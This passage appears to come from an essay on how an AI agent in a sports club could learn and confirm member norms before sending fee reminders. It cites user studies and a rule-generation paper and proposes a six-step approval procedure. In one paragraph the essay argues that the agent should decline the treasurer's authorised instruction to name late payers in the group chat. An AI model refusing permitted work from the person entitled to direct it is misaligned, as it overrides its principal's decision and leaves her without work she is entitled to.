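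Four labs used CHOIR for a month. Members asked 107 questions, and CHOIR could answer 45 of them from the documents. The directors made 38 updates, but only 11 went through CHOIR, and the rest were direct edits. Six of those 11 were in the lab of one of the researchers. Only three students proposed updates, five in total. Others worried that a mistake would stay in the documents and mislead people, or thought their experience was too specific to count as a rule.

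These problems would probably be worse for norms. A student who knows the right course code can correct a wrong one, but a club member who proposes "don't name people who owe money" may reveal that she owes some. Students shared only 11 questions with colleagues through CHOIR's sharing feature, six of them anonymously. The club's agent should offer anonymity too, and present a norm as provisional so that members don't feel they are making a permanent rule.

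The director's approval also does less to establish a norm than to establish a fact about expenses. If a treasurer authorises a way of sending reminders, the other members may still not expect or approve of it. To find out whether they do, the agent could privately ask everyone how the club should contact people about money, without mentioning anyone's debt, and publish only the totals. This step is also the most likely to reveal pluralistic ignorance.

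Once members have agreed on a rule, the agent needs a version it can check. *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* (Kong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes rules an organisation can verify against its own records. In the paper's example, a language model asked for a restaurant attendance rule may rely on staff testimony that nobody records. The system instead divides a rule into five parts and builds it from options that match the available logs. It changes one or two parts at a time, favouring combinations that fit together and rely on recorded evidence, then turns the result into prose. On 88 test goals, this raised the average quality score assigned by GPT-5.1 from 68.8% to 81.0%.

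The researchers supplied the goal of each rule, so the system doesn't discover norms. But its five parts are a useful form for one that the club has confirmed:

| Part | The club's rule |
|---|---|
| Scope | Messages from the agent about unpaid fees |
| Trigger | The bank record shows a fee 14 days overdue |
| Norm | Write to the member privately and name nobody in the group chat |
| Evidence | The bank record and the log of messages the agent has sent |
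| Procedure | The treasurer approves each reminder, and without approval the agent sends nothing |

A program couldn't enforce "Don't embarrass anyone," because no log records embarrassment. It can enforce a rule against naming people, but that rule covers less than members care about. "Two of our defenders still haven't paid" names nobody, yet everyone would know who they were. A person or a separate model therefore still has to read the draft.

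### From the old reminders to a private message

The following procedure for the club is a proposal. Researchers have tested its parts separately, mostly on facts, academic papers, synthetic chats or code, but nobody has tested them together in a real group.

1. The bank record shows that Tom, Priya and Sam are 14 days late. The agent checks the fixed limits and the constitution, and finds that reminders are the treasurer's job.
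2. It searches the chat for the situation, for objections and for private handling, using only messages that the intended reader may see. It finds the two public reminders, the "ouch" and the new treasurer's request for privacy, each with its author, date and replies.
3. It looks for reasons to doubt each precedent. Both reminders came from one man who left 14 months ago, and one drew an objection. Ten payments have been late since then, and nobody has posted a public reminder. Recency weights, author limits and checks for planted messages can help at this point, but none of them decides the question.
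4. It drafts a norm, "Contact late payers privately", with links to the evidence and a note that this may be only the new treasurer's preference.
5. It sends the draft to the treasurer and asks whether the norm is right and, separately, whether it may send the reminders for her.
6. If she agrees to both, the agent writes to each late payer alone. A separate check compares each message with the limits and the confirmed norm, without seeing the old reminders. If she refuses or doesn't reply, the agent sends nothing.

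Tom might then receive "Hi Tom, this is the club's assistant, writing for the treasurer. Your subs are two weeks overdue. Message her if you'd like more time." Nobody else sees it, so the assistant can send it at a lower probability of being welcome than the 80% threshold for a public reminder. If an unwelcome private message does half as much harm as a welcome one does good, the threshold falls to 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 33%.

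The treasurer might instead reply that the agent should name all three in the chat. She has the authority to run the club's collections, and some clubs would see no harm in public naming. But the only evidence that members accept it is old and disputed, and the people it would hurt haven't agreed to it. The agent should decline and let her decide whether to post the reminder herself. If the members later approve public reminders in an anonymous vote, including a clear majority of those who have paid late, the case for declining becomes much weaker. The developer then has to decide whether naming debtors belongs among the fixed limits.

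A longer procedure can fail in more places. If each of the six steps worked 95% of the time and failures were independent, all six would work only 74% of the time. Many failures would be harmless, because a search that finds nothing or a treasurer who doesn't reply leads to silence. The dangerous failures are sending a reminder that nobody authorised and sending a private message to the wrong reader. An ordinary program can guard against both by checking a recorded permission and a list of recipients before sending anything, so these checks don't have to depend on a language model's judgment of what the club accepts.
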